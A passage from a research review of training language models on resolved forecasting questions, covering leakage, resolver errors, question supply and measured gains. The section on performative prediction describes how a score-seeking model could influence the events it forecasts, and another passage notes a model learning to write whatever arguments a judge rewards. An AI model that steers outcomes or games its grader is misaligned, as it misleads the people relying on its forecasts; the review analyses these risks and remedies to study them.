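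Even partial recall of an outcome is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leaked information as moving a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. This leaves (1 − w) times the original error, and because the Brier score squares the error, the score falls by a share w(2 − w). Suppose a model would forecast 60% without the leak for an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.04. A reward based on the Brier score would therefore strongly favour attempts that draw on such memories, especially when the outcome was a surprise.

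Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff can't by itself detect leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to a crowd forecast. A model has more knowledge of the world as it was near its cutoff, and this legitimate advantage looks the same as leakage. To separate the two, an auditor needs a baseline, such as another model known to be free of leakage. A sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff would also be evidence of leakage, because ordinary knowledge should go out of date gradually.

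### Questions that resolved early

Researchers can train only on questions that have resolved, and this can bias the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knew in 2025 that the question had resolved could rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

The bias is strongest for events that can happen at any time before a distant deadline. Suppose a forecasting site opens 100 questions on whether various treaties will be signed within five years, and each unsigned treaty has a 10% chance of being signed each year. About 41 will be signed by the deadline. After one year, though, only about ten questions will have resolved, all of them "yes". A model trained on those ten would learn that such treaties always get signed.

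Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used collection had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another. They propose using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of collection. Turtel and colleagues followed this rule for their Polymarket test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

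Discarding questions can create a similar bias. Han and colleagues drop questions that lack an outcome, sometimes because the source is slow to publish and sometimes because the event was postponed or cancelled. If the program drops a question about a postponed rocket launch instead of recording that the launch didn't take place, launches will go ahead on time more often in the remaining questions than in reality. For their separate daily benchmark, the team waits an extra day before looking up outcomes, which recovers some of the missing answers.

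### Mistakes by the resolver

Bosse and colleagues provide the best measurement of how often an automatic resolver is wrong. An expert forecaster resolved 100 of their 1,499 questions by hand, taking 13 minutes on each, and disagreed with the automatic result on four. Two had been resolved incorrectly, one as yes and one as no. The other two should have been annulled because the data they depended on was never available. The team estimates from this sample that the error rate is 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). It also estimates that 3.9% of its questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

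These results are good, but they come from a careful process. The 1,499 questions were filtered from 14,073 drafts, and up to four agents resolved each one. Even so, outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and called another 17% trivial or uninteresting. A system that uses a single model to resolve less thoroughly filtered questions will probably make more mistakes.

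Agents also tend to fail on the same questions, so voting among several of them doesn't help much. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list by the end of 2025. The three Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on ordinary search results, and additions to the list don't always make the news. Finding the answer meant searching the official database, and current agents are bad at filling in search forms and extracting figures from long documents.

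The effect of resolver errors on training depends on their pattern. If a resolver reverses a share e of outcomes at random, an event with probability p is recorded as a "yes" with probability p + e(1 − 2p). Under a proper scoring rule, the model then gets the highest expected reward by forecasting that probability instead of p. If the resolver instead misses a share m of the events that happened, the best forecast is p(1 − m). The table gives the forecast with the highest expected reward in each case.

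| True probability | 5% of outcomes reversed at random | 30% of real events missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 32% | 21% |
| 70% | 68% | 49% |

Random grading mistakes pull forecasts slightly towards 50%, which does little harm except for very unlikely or very likely events. Missed events do more damage to forecasts of likely events. More training questions would not correct either problem.

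Questions that ask for a name also depend on a model to judge whether an answer matches the recorded one. In OpenForesight, manual checks found these judgments at least 95% accurate. Another model, given the source article, reached the recorded answer for 95% of the training questions. This second check confirms that the question fits the article but can't detect a mistake in the article.

### Good scores for bad reasoning

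Even a perfect resolver grades only the final forecast. Lee and colleagues call this the simple reward structure problem. They argue that reaching the correct answer in mathematics is nearly impossible without sound steps along the way, whereas a forecasting model can move its answer towards 0% or 100% without any evidence and often be rewarded for it.

Suppose a model attempts a yes/no question 100 times. It finds evidence that settles the question in 20 attempts and guesses in the other 80. About 40 of the guesses will be right, so two thirds of the 60 correct answers are guesses, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before them. If the question instead asks for a name, and a guess is right one time in 20, only 4 of the 24 correct answers are guesses.

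More training questions reduce the part of this problem caused by outcome noise, but they don't help when good and bad reasoning lead to the same forecast. One attempt might give Svyrydenko a 60% chance because of reports that the president wanted a new government, and another because of a false memory that he had already nominated her. Both attempts get the same reward whatever parliament does. Training discourages a bad habit only if the habit makes forecasts worse overall across the training questions.

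Some question sets also reward a rule of thumb so well that the model has little reason to do anything else. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will happen within three months almost always resolve "no". A model that always forecasts 5% would do well on these questions without reading any articles. A good forecaster should know this rule, but applying it doesn't teach the model to weigh evidence.

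Lee and colleagues suggest adding auxiliary labels, which are extra rewards for something other than the main outcome, such as the quality of the reasoning. Turtel and colleagues used a simple version when they penalized gibberish. A more ambitious version would train a reward model on experts' choices between pairs of arguments. Grading the reasoning would catch the false memory about Svyrydenko if the judge checked the claim. But it would also bring back the model judge, along with the errors it misses and the risk that the model being trained learns to write whatever arguments the judge scores highly.

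The other type uses subquestions. A model that forecasts a presidential election might also have to forecast whether a particular candidate will lead the polls in October and whether two rivals will form an alliance. A forecaster who understands the race should do well on all of these, while a lucky guess about the winner earns only part of the reward. Each subquestion has its own outcome, so the grade still depends on real events. Lee and colleagues would let a model write some subquestions with hindsight, choosing the events that turned out to matter. The risk is that the forecaster could infer from a question about an alliance that an alliance was important.

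Lee and colleagues don't test either remedy in training. Bosse and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for subquestions. They had a model research and forecast three to five subquestions before answering each of 500 main questions, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The score improved in 94% of resampled versions of the data. Subquestions therefore seem to contain useful information, but Bosse and colleagues didn't train the model on them, and the model did the extra research two days after the original research.

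### Can a forecast change the event?

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecaster can't affect what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption openly, and notes that most later work relies on it. The assumption often fails for public forecasts. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the example of inflation forecasts, which affect how people spend and so affect inflation.

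Suppose an influential model publishes a probability f that a bank will suffer a run, and the forecast frightens depositors, so that the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6f. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because it leads to a chance of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If the model forecasts 0%, the chance falls to 20%, and if it forecasts 100%, the chance rises to 80%. The expected score is 0.20 in both cases. Both forecasts are wrong by 20 points, yet they score better than the accurate one because they make the outcome easier to predict. They also score the same as each other, although a run is four times as likely after the second.

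A model trained on past events can't earn a higher reward by influencing the outcome, because a forecast made today about July 2025 can't affect what happened then. Live training removes this guarantee in principle. In the experiment by Han and colleagues the risk was negligible, because the agents could only search the web and the program stored their forecasts until the events were over. There would be a real incentive to influence outcomes if a company published a model's forecasts, or let the model act on them, and then trained it further on the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring feedback from deployed models, though they haven't yet evaluated it.

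Training only on past events may not be enough if the model is later used in the present. A model that has learned to seek good scores in general, and not just to report its honest estimate, might start to influence events once it can. Hudson lists this as one of four ways the problem could arise, but the concern is theoretical, and Hudson's own experiments use a toy environment. We can't tell from high scores on past events whether training has produced such a model.

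Changing the scoring rule can reduce a forecaster's incentive to influence the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model of yes/no forecasting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a forecaster's influence is limited, some rule will bring its best yes/no forecast as close as desired to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Hudson proposes having two models forecast what would follow from each possible decision, and rewarding each by its score minus the other's. Making the world more predictable then raises both scores equally, so neither model gains. The proof assumes that both models know the true probabilities, which no real forecaster does.

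## How many usable questions does the world supply?

Prediction sites resolve many questions, but few are useful for training. In Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), Mantic counts about 848,000 numerical questions that resolved in 2026 on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi. Removing duplicates leaves about 304,000, and excluding sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices reduces that to 6,600. Excluding trivial questions, such as how many views a video will get, leaves 3,900, fewer than one in 200 of the original total.

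Most of this reduction reflects Mantic's choice of subjects rather than a lack of outcomes. A question about tomorrow's temperature in Dallas has a clear outcome, and Han and colleagues train on questions like that. But it mostly tests whether a model can find a weather forecast, so it adds little for training judgement about politics or business.

Growth of the sites doesn't necessarily bring more usable questions. *Forecast-Dojo* started with 13,671 Polymarket events from the nine months beginning in June 2025 and 13,920 from the next three months, about three times as many per month. Yet the number that passed its filters fell from about 149 a month to 77. Part of the drop came from requiring each event to open and close within its period, which excluded questions longer than three months from the second period. The requirement for steady trading, which makes the market price a reliable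 comparison, removed the most events in both periods. A project that needs only the outcomes could relax this requirement and keep more events.

### Questions from news and other websites

News articles supply more questions. For OpenForesight, Chandak and colleagues drafted 744,963 questions from 248,321 articles and kept 52,183, or about one for every five articles. A validity check removed 60% of the drafts. Keeping only one question per article removed another 138,000, and a filter on answer type, which excluded numbers, removed 88,000. The last two cuts were design choices, so the same articles could have supplied more questions. Mantic, which prefers numerical questions, generated 45,000 from the news for training.

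OpenForesight's questions came from five outlets and resolved over 16 months, a rate of about 39,000 a year. Stricter selection yields far fewer. *FutureSim* took 330 questions from three months of Al Jazeera's coverage, and *WorldReasoner* (2026), which tests whether agents forecast for valid reasons, has 248 news questions from a collection of 14,141 articles. Both are tests, so a few hundred good questions are enough.

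Han and colleagues get the highest rate by filling in templates with data from 72 websites. Their system produces about 2,047 candidate questions a day and keeps 500, a limit the team chose. That would be 182,500 questions a year, or about 122,000 without the third whose outcomes the system can't retrieve in time.

| Source of questions | Starting number | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical questions on three prediction sites, 2026 | 848,000 | 3,900 | 0.5% |
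| Polymarket events, June 2025 to May 2026 | 27,591 | 1,568 | 5.7% |
| OpenForesight's drafts from news articles | 744,963 | 52,183 | 7.0% |
| Templates filled from 72 websites, per day | 2,047 | 500 | 24% |

### Comparison with mathematics and code

A set of 52,183 questions is respectably large by current standards. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains on DeepScaleR, a widely available set of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Other recent mathematics sets are much smaller, and their makers discard most of the problems they collect. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reduced roughly 20,000 problems to 4,325, and *PaCoRe* (2026) began with 717,000 and used about 1,700 in its first stage of training and 2,400 in its second.

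Mathematics supplies many more usable problems, however. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports extracting about 980 million problems from web pages and keeping about a million, selected for competition-level difficulty and for agreement among eight solutions written by a model. Some of the agreed answers will be wrong, but the set is about 20 times the size of OpenForesight.

Sets of coding tasks range from 5,545 in *CodeMidas* (2026) to about 800,000 in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), with more than 100,000 in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). Developers can make more coding tasks, for instance by putting new bugs into working software, but they can't create extra elections to get more forecasting questions.

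A model can also reuse mathematics problems more than forecasting questions, because practising on them repeatedly doesn't teach it anything false. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run used 32 questions in each of its 10,400 steps, or 332,800 counting repeats. If a forecasting run of that length showed each question only once, to stop the model memorizing lucky outcomes, it would need more than six times as many questions as OpenForesight contains.

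Turtel and colleagues improved a model's forecasts by training it on only 5,120 questions. But when Chandak and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on more and more of OpenForesight, its scores kept improving, so a larger supply would probably have helped.

### Questions that share a cause

The number of questions overstates how much a model can learn from them, because many outcomes depend on the same event. Suppose fuel prices jump and five airlines miss their profit forecasts as a result. For training, those five results are closer to one independent example than to five.

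If n questions come in clusters of m, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the standard statistical correction counts them as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions. With clusters of five and a correlation of 0.3, 10,000 questions count as 10,000 / 2.2, or about 4,500. The table shows how quickly this number falls as the clusters get larger.

| Questions per cluster | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
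|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,100 | 4,500 |
| 20 | 3,400 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 920 | 330 |

Writing more questions about the same events soon adds little. The first example has 2,000 clusters, and at a correlation of 0.3 their total weight cannexceed 2,000 / 0.3, or about 6,700, however many questions each cluster contains.

These correlations are only illustrations. The correlation that matters is the one left after a forecaster has used the available evidence, since forecasts can already account for a foreseeable rise in fuel prices. The formula describes how well the data can reveal a general fault, such as overconfidence, but five questions about one crisis may still teach a model five different facts about airlines. Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions concern one passage, and *Position* (2025) shows that the usual error bars are then unreliable.

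Some dependence between questions is easy to see because they are about the same event. The forecasting tutorial from Thinking Machines gets 5,232 questions from 869 events, a few of which have more than 100 questions each. Three of the questions are about the match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid, and once Paris has won, all three answers are known. The tutorial puts all the questions about an event in either the training set or the validation set, so that the model isn't tested on an event whose result it saw in training.

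Dependence between questions is harder to spot when they look different. Bosse and colleagues sorted their 1,499 questions by topic and found 121 about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 about oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. A language model compared random pairs within each topic and rated 70% of them completely different. That is good evidence against duplicates, but a single ceasefire could still settle many of the Gaza questions at once.

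The number of forecasts can also far exceed the number of outcomes. To demonstrate its agent, Mantic had it make 100,000 forecasts of 2027 revenue and earnings per share for the companies in the S&P 500 share index. Each company has forecasts for 50 scenarios, both if the scenario happens and if it doesn't. But each company will report only one revenue figure and one earnings figure for the year, so there will be only about 1,000 outcomes to grade the forecasts against. Half of the forecasts will never be graded, because the condition they assume won't occur.

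### Questions that expire

A question no longer cleanly tests foresight once a newer model's training text includes the outcome. OpenForesight ends in April 2025, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that any fixed collection loses value as developers move to newer models. The models tested in *Forecast-Dojo* include GPT-5.4, with a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a cutoff of February 2026. Mantic trained Inkling 2 Small, which has a cutoff of 15 September 2026, ten weeks before Mantic published its results.

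For a model that recent, only ten weeks of outcomes are certain to be unseen, rather than a year's worth. At OpenForesight's rate, that is about 7,500 questions. Mantic tested its agent only on questions asked after the cutoff, but its training pool seems to include older ones. Its sample question about ships in the Persian Gulf had a deadline of 30 June 2026, so the answer may have been in the model's pretraining data, although the model is unlikely to have memorized such an obscure figure.

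Using an older model gives researchers more events to work with. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, released in July 2025, on events from the following seven months. But older models are less capable and know less about recent developments, as Lee and colleagues point out. The wait for outcomes also limits the supply, because a question that takes a year to resolve cannot be used ten weeks after a model's cutoff.

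Researchers can replace expired questions by running the same program on fresh news, as long as they can still collect it. Chandak and colleagues report that many established outlets have barred automated collection of their articles since 2025, which limited the sources for their final test. Other outlets will still cover major events, so the loss probably matters most for local and specialist news.

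### Ways to add more questions

In 2025, when training sets held about 10,000 questions, Lee and colleagues expected that combining prediction markets, public databases and web pages could raise the number above 100,000. Each additional source has a weakness.

Official statistics could supply the most questions. Lee and colleagues suggest FRED, a database of mainly US economic figures, and DBnomics, which gathers data from nearly 100 providers. They think such databases could yield hundreds of thousands of questions even from a limited period. But economic figures tend to rise and fall together. By the formula above, 1,000 indicators for the same quarter, with a correlation of 0.3, count as only about three independent ones. A model would learn very little from them about how often the economy as a whole surprises forecasters, though more about how one indicator differs from another. Lee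 and colleagues recommend choosing figures that move independently, which further reduces the supply.

Company reports are less uniform. US companies must describe their risks in regular filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn 2,820 filings from 1,953 companies into 6,109 questions. One question is whether the betting company DraftKings will disclose by 30 June 2025 that a ban has made it stop operating in any US state. If each company's four regular reports a year yielded questions at the same rate, the total would be about 17,000 a year. The answers are the weak part, because the same model takes them from the company's later filings, and a "no" may mean only that the company didn't mention the event.

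There are far more events from before the cutoff, and a model hasn't memorized all of them. For example, it may have learned about two products launched together but not which sold better. Lee and colleagues cite a project that trained a model on 7,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea would perform better on a benchmark. Untrained systems did no better than chance, but the trained one was right on 77% of 1,500 pairs from after the cutoff, which it could not have memorized. Lee and colleagues say it is an open question whether practice on such comparisons improves forecasts of other kinds of events.

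They also propose inventing outcomes. The model would read real news up to a chosen date, then fictional articles leading up to, for example, the failure of a SpaceX launch that in fact succeeded. The model couldn't answer from memory, and the supply of questions would have no obvious limit. But a language model would then decide what happens, and resolved events are attractive mainly because no model decides their outcomes.

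Asking about the same event on several dates is the best-tested way to get more questions. Ye and colleagues used it to turn 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Training on these instead of on one date per event improved the multi-option Brier score on later events from 0.668 to 0.626. The gain was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. But the extra dates add no new outcomes, so if an event ended in a fluke, the model is graded against that fluke about four times. Part of the gain may also come from repeating tasks less often, since the single-date version had the same training budget per step but far fewer tasks.

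### Which kinds of question are plentiful

The world supplies many short-range questions about things people measure regularly, such as prices, temperatures and economic indicators. These could fill a training set of several hundred thousand questions a year. But their outcomes are the most likely to be correlated, and answering many of them depends more on a good data source than on good judgement.

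The supply of questions about news events that do need judgement is moderate. If OpenForesight's 39,000 questions a year came in clusters of five with a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 18,000 independent questions, or about 3,400 in the ten weeks after a new model's cutoff. Adding outlets would increase the number of questions faster than the number of separate events, because outlets report much of the same news. This supply is enough for experiments of the size researchers have run so far, but a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would require heavy repetition.

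Questions about rare or slow events, such as how a banking crisis will spread or whether a school reform will work, are scarce. Writing better questions can't change that, because few such events begin and end between one model's cutoff and the next.

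## How much better do models become at forecasting?

Training on resolved events usually makes a model clearly better at forecasting, and often lets a small model forecast as well as a much larger one without this training. No published test yet shows a model with this training clearly outperforming the best systems without it. In the experiments that allow an estimate, better calibration accounts for from a sixth to more than half of the improvement. Most of the rest comes from getting better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

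The table lists the main experiments with published scores from before and after training. Each experiment used its own test questions, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Model and date | Training questions | Score | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 2025 | 110,000 | Brier (lower is better) | 0.215 | 0.190 | o1: 0.202; Polymarket prices: 0.151 |
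| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | 5,120 | Brier | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b, March 2026 | About 10,000 | Metaculus baseline score (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 | Same forecast every time: 22.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 2026 | 1,024 | Brier | 0.200 | 0.171 | Same forecast every time: 0.229 |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | 1,024 | Brier | 0.205 | 0.153 | Same forecast every time: 0.229 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, October 2026 | 3,965, from 1,028 events | Multi-option Brier (lower is better) | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624; equal probabilities: 0.771 |

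### Forecasting from supplied articles

In the earliest of these experiments, Turtel and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model each question along with recent news headlines. They tested it on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all asked after the last training question had resolved. Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the model and Polymarket's own prices. The trained model narrowly beat o1, a leading reasoning model at the time. It scored 0.190 after training on 10,000 real questions and 100,000 generated ones, with seven forecasts combined for each test question. The best model trained only on the real questions scored 0.199, which is not clearly better than o1's 0.202.

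The team also simulated betting one share on every test question. The trained model made $52 on stakes of $433, while o1 made $39. A forecaster less accurate than the market can still profit if it disagrees with the price in the right direction. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the model's forecast is 80%. The forecast is further from the true chance than the price is, but the model buys a share and makes 9 cents on average after a one-cent fee. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

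Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster8B, the 8-billion-parameter model they trained, on 302 free-text questions from May to August 2025. The questions came from five news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions. OpenForecaster8B got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. It gave the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, but a little less often than the other large models in the comparison. It had the highest accuracy on 86 questions from FutureX, a public forecasting benchmark, but GPT-OSS-120B was well ahead on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

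The improvement also varied by subject. On the team's validation questions, accuracy on world news rose from 22% to 33%, while accuracy on sport stayed at 43%. There were only 20 world news questions, so the world news result is imprecise. The improvement also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 25 percentage points in accuracy on the test set, but it had no earlier reinforcement learning, so some of that gain probably came from learning to reason through a question at all.

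Turtel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B and tested it on 293 Metaculus questions, where its Brier score fell by 27%. The untrained model had scored 0.247, barely better than assigning 50% to every question. On 500 generated questions like those used in training, the score fell less, from 0.243 to 0.198. The trained model beat Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size, on both sets.

Mantic's March 2026 experiment, described in its post for Thinking Machines, started from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and gave it research summaries that other agents had prepared. Training raised the model's Metaculus baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8, which put it marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with the same research. The baseline score is a log score rescaled so that always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability on the actual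 outcome from 65% to 69%.

The trained models may have seen answers to some of this test's questions during training. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. A research summary for a late training question could therefore mention how an earlier test question turned out. The untrained models in the comparison never saw those summaries, so any leak would help only the trained models.

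The forecasting tutorial from Thinking Machines compares models with a simple baseline that predicts the training set's share of "yes" outcomes for every question. The baseline's Brier score is 0.229 (lower is better). Before training, Qwen3.8-27B beat it by 0.029 and GLM-5.3 by 0.024. After training on 1,024 questions, the margins were 0.059 and 0.077. The validation events date from 20 October 2025 or later, so if GLM-5.3's pretraining text runs past that date, some of its larger gain could be recall.

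### Forecasting with search tools

In April 2026, Han and colleagues trained three small agents, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on live questions for eight days. They tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose, while Brier scores and calibration errors fell, and the gains appeared in most subject areas. On a separate benchmark of up to 50 questions a day, some of the trained agents beat GPT-5.4 with web search. But some of the gain may have come from copying the prediction-market prices the agents could see.

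Levy's 2026 essay, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, makes the boldest claim. DeepSeek V3.1, trained with time-masked tools for a few thousand dollars, easily beat much larger closed models on 100 random questions from a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament for AI systems. With so few questions, luck could shift an average Brier score by about 0.02. Levy also entered one trained version in live Metaculus competitions in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars, which is consistent with the result but not decisive. Levy concedes that the model still falls short of the best AI forecasting systems, which do much more research and combine several models.

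In a better-controlled experiment, Ye and colleagues compared their trained agent with other versions of GLM-4.5-Air on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026. The models forecast each event on several dates. Training raised the share of forecasts whose most likely option was correct from 41.6% to 50.5%. It also brought the multi-option Brier score, where lower is better, to 0.626, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools. On FutureX, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528, still worse than Sonnet's 0.497.

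BLF, a research procedure that involves no training, also improved GLM-4.5-Air's score on the Polymarket events, from 0.731 to 0.671. That is more than half of the gain from training, but on FutureX BLF achieved only about a quarter of it. Better instructions and tools can therefore produce only part of the gain from training.

A third version of the model used Chandak and colleagues' method, which trains a model to forecast from supplied articles. When it had to search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its score on the Polymarket events worsened to 0.765, but its FutureX score improved to 0.583. Training on supplied articles apparently doesn't teach a model to do its own research, and may even make it search less.

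Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 (0.256), at about 5% of the cost. Both scores were worse than the 0.250 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Both scores were poor partly because the team hid market prices and kept only questions that the market had put between 10% and 90%. The questions were still somewhat predictable, since the market prices themselves scored 0.189.

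Mantic's November 2026 post for Thinking Machines describes its newest agent, which is about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort and costs a fifteenth as much per forecast. The test used 200 numerical questions asked after the model's knowledge cutoff. The agent's improvement on Mantic's generated questions carried over to questions from public forecasting sites. But the training reward depended partly on reference forecasts from several leading models, so the agent may have reached their level by imitating them. The result is therefore strong evidence that training can make good forecasts cheap, but weaker evidence about how much a model can learn from outcomes alone.

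### Better calibration or better judgement?

A forecaster's Brier score can improve because its probabilities become more honest or because it gets better at telling which events are likely. A standard formula separates the two:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

A researcher first groups forecasts by their stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and how often the events in the group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often events happened in each group and how often they happened overall. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

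Suppose 70% of a set of events happen. A forecaster who says 90% every time has a calibration error of 0.2² = 0.04, no discrimination and an uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, for a score of 0.25. Saying 70% every time removes the calibration error and lowers the score to 0.21, although the forecaster still can't tell which events are more likely. A better-informed forecaster might correctly give half the events 90% and the other half 50%. That adds 0.04 of discrimination, which lowers the score to 0.17.

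Chandak and colleagues give examples of both kinds of change. One question asked which agency drivers in Northern Ireland would apply to for a replacement licence. The model wrongly answered DVLA, the agency for Great Britain, both before and after training, but its confidence fell from 70% to 20%. Another question asked who would lead the 2025 Tour de France after stage eight. Before training, the model guessed Jonas Vingegaard with 10% confidence. After training, it correctly named Tadej Pogačar with 60% confidence.

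#### Estimating the share from calibration

The published figures for the two models trained by Turtel and colleagues allow a rough split. The calibration error in the formula is an average of squared gaps, so it must be at least the square of the average gap, which is the expected calibration error.

| Test | Fall in Brier score | Part from calibration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket | 0.025 | 0.004 | 16% |
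| Qwen3-32B on Metaculus | 0.068 | 0.036 | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B on generated questions | 0.045 | 0.026 | 58% |

These shares are probably too low, because the gaps are never equal across groups and an untrained model's larger gaps can vary more. The contrast between the models makes sense because the 14-billion-parameter model had little to correct. Its expected calibration error started at only 0.089, while Turtel and colleagues measured 0.218 for untrained Qwen3-32B on Metaculus. Training reduced the Qwen3-32B error to 0.104 on Metaculus, and the trained model's error on the generated questions was 0.060. With 500 questions in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.05 by chance.

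Calibration is the easier part to improve without training the model. A simple statistical correction, fitted to a few hundred resolved questions, can make overconfident probabilities less extreme. If such a correction worked perfectly, untrained Qwen3-32B's score on Metaculus would improve from 0.247 to about 0.200. That would be a stronger baseline than the one the team used, which took the median of seven forecasts and left calibration slightly worse, at 0.229. The trained model scored 0.179, better than perfect calibration alone would achieve, so it must also have become better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

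A similar calculation works for free-text answers. In one of Chandak and colleagues' comparisons, training raised accuracy on the validation questions from 19.3% to 22.4%. It also raised the adapted Brier score, for which higher is better, from −0.009 to 0.086. If the untrained model had given every answer 19.3% confidence, it would have scored 0.193² = 0.037, so correcting its average confidence would have produced about half of the gain in Brier score.

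Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage forecasts that just repeat the base rate, which is how often such events happen. The models in the Thinking Machines tutorial did better than that. GLM-5.3's accuracy, the share of questions on which it favoured the right side of 50%, rose from 72.5% to 78.3%, and making every forecast less extreme would not have changed which side it favoured.

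#### Finding evidence and using it

Ye and colleagues provide the most direct test of what an agent learns. They collected the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training, then had both versions forecast from each set without tools. The table gives the multi-option Brier scores.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
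|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

The trained agent's articles improved the score by about 0.015, whichever version of the model read them. They also improved the scores of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 0.011 and 0.012. The trained model's better use of the same articles improved the score by about 0.059, about four times as much as the articles themselves did.

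More than half of that advantage, 0.035, remained when the models had no articles to read. Without articles, the untrained model scored worse than the 0.771 that comes from giving every option the same probability, and the trained model scored about 0.771, so training here mostly removed unjustified confidence. The remaining 0.024 or so is more likely to reflect improved judgement, because it appears only when the models have evidence to weigh.

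The untrained model also scored better when it forecast afterwards from the articles it had found (0.702) than when it searched and forecast in one session (0.731). The trained model scored almost the same both ways. So about 0.03 of the total gain of 0.105 seems to come from handling the long session better, which is useful for an agent but not specific to forecasting.

#### Consistent probabilities

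Training can also make forecasts more consistent. For instance, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. If they don't, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit from the difference. Chandak and colleagues checked ten such rules on questions about events up to 2028, and a measure of inconsistency based on that profit fell by 44% after training. The improvement was smallest, at 13% to 23%, on the two rules about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a recession if oil prices double. Greater consistency doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate, since a forecaster who always says 50% would also satisfy the rule that opposites add up to 100%.

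### Trained models and the best untrained systems

General models with good research tools have achieved most of the public successes in AI forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical system as a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold, a program that takes it through a long research process. Mantic used no forecasting-specific training when it beat the community forecast and most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, according to its March post for Thinking Machines.

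These systems have improved quickly. Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of its ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's score against the professionals, where zero means a tie:

| Period | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
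| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

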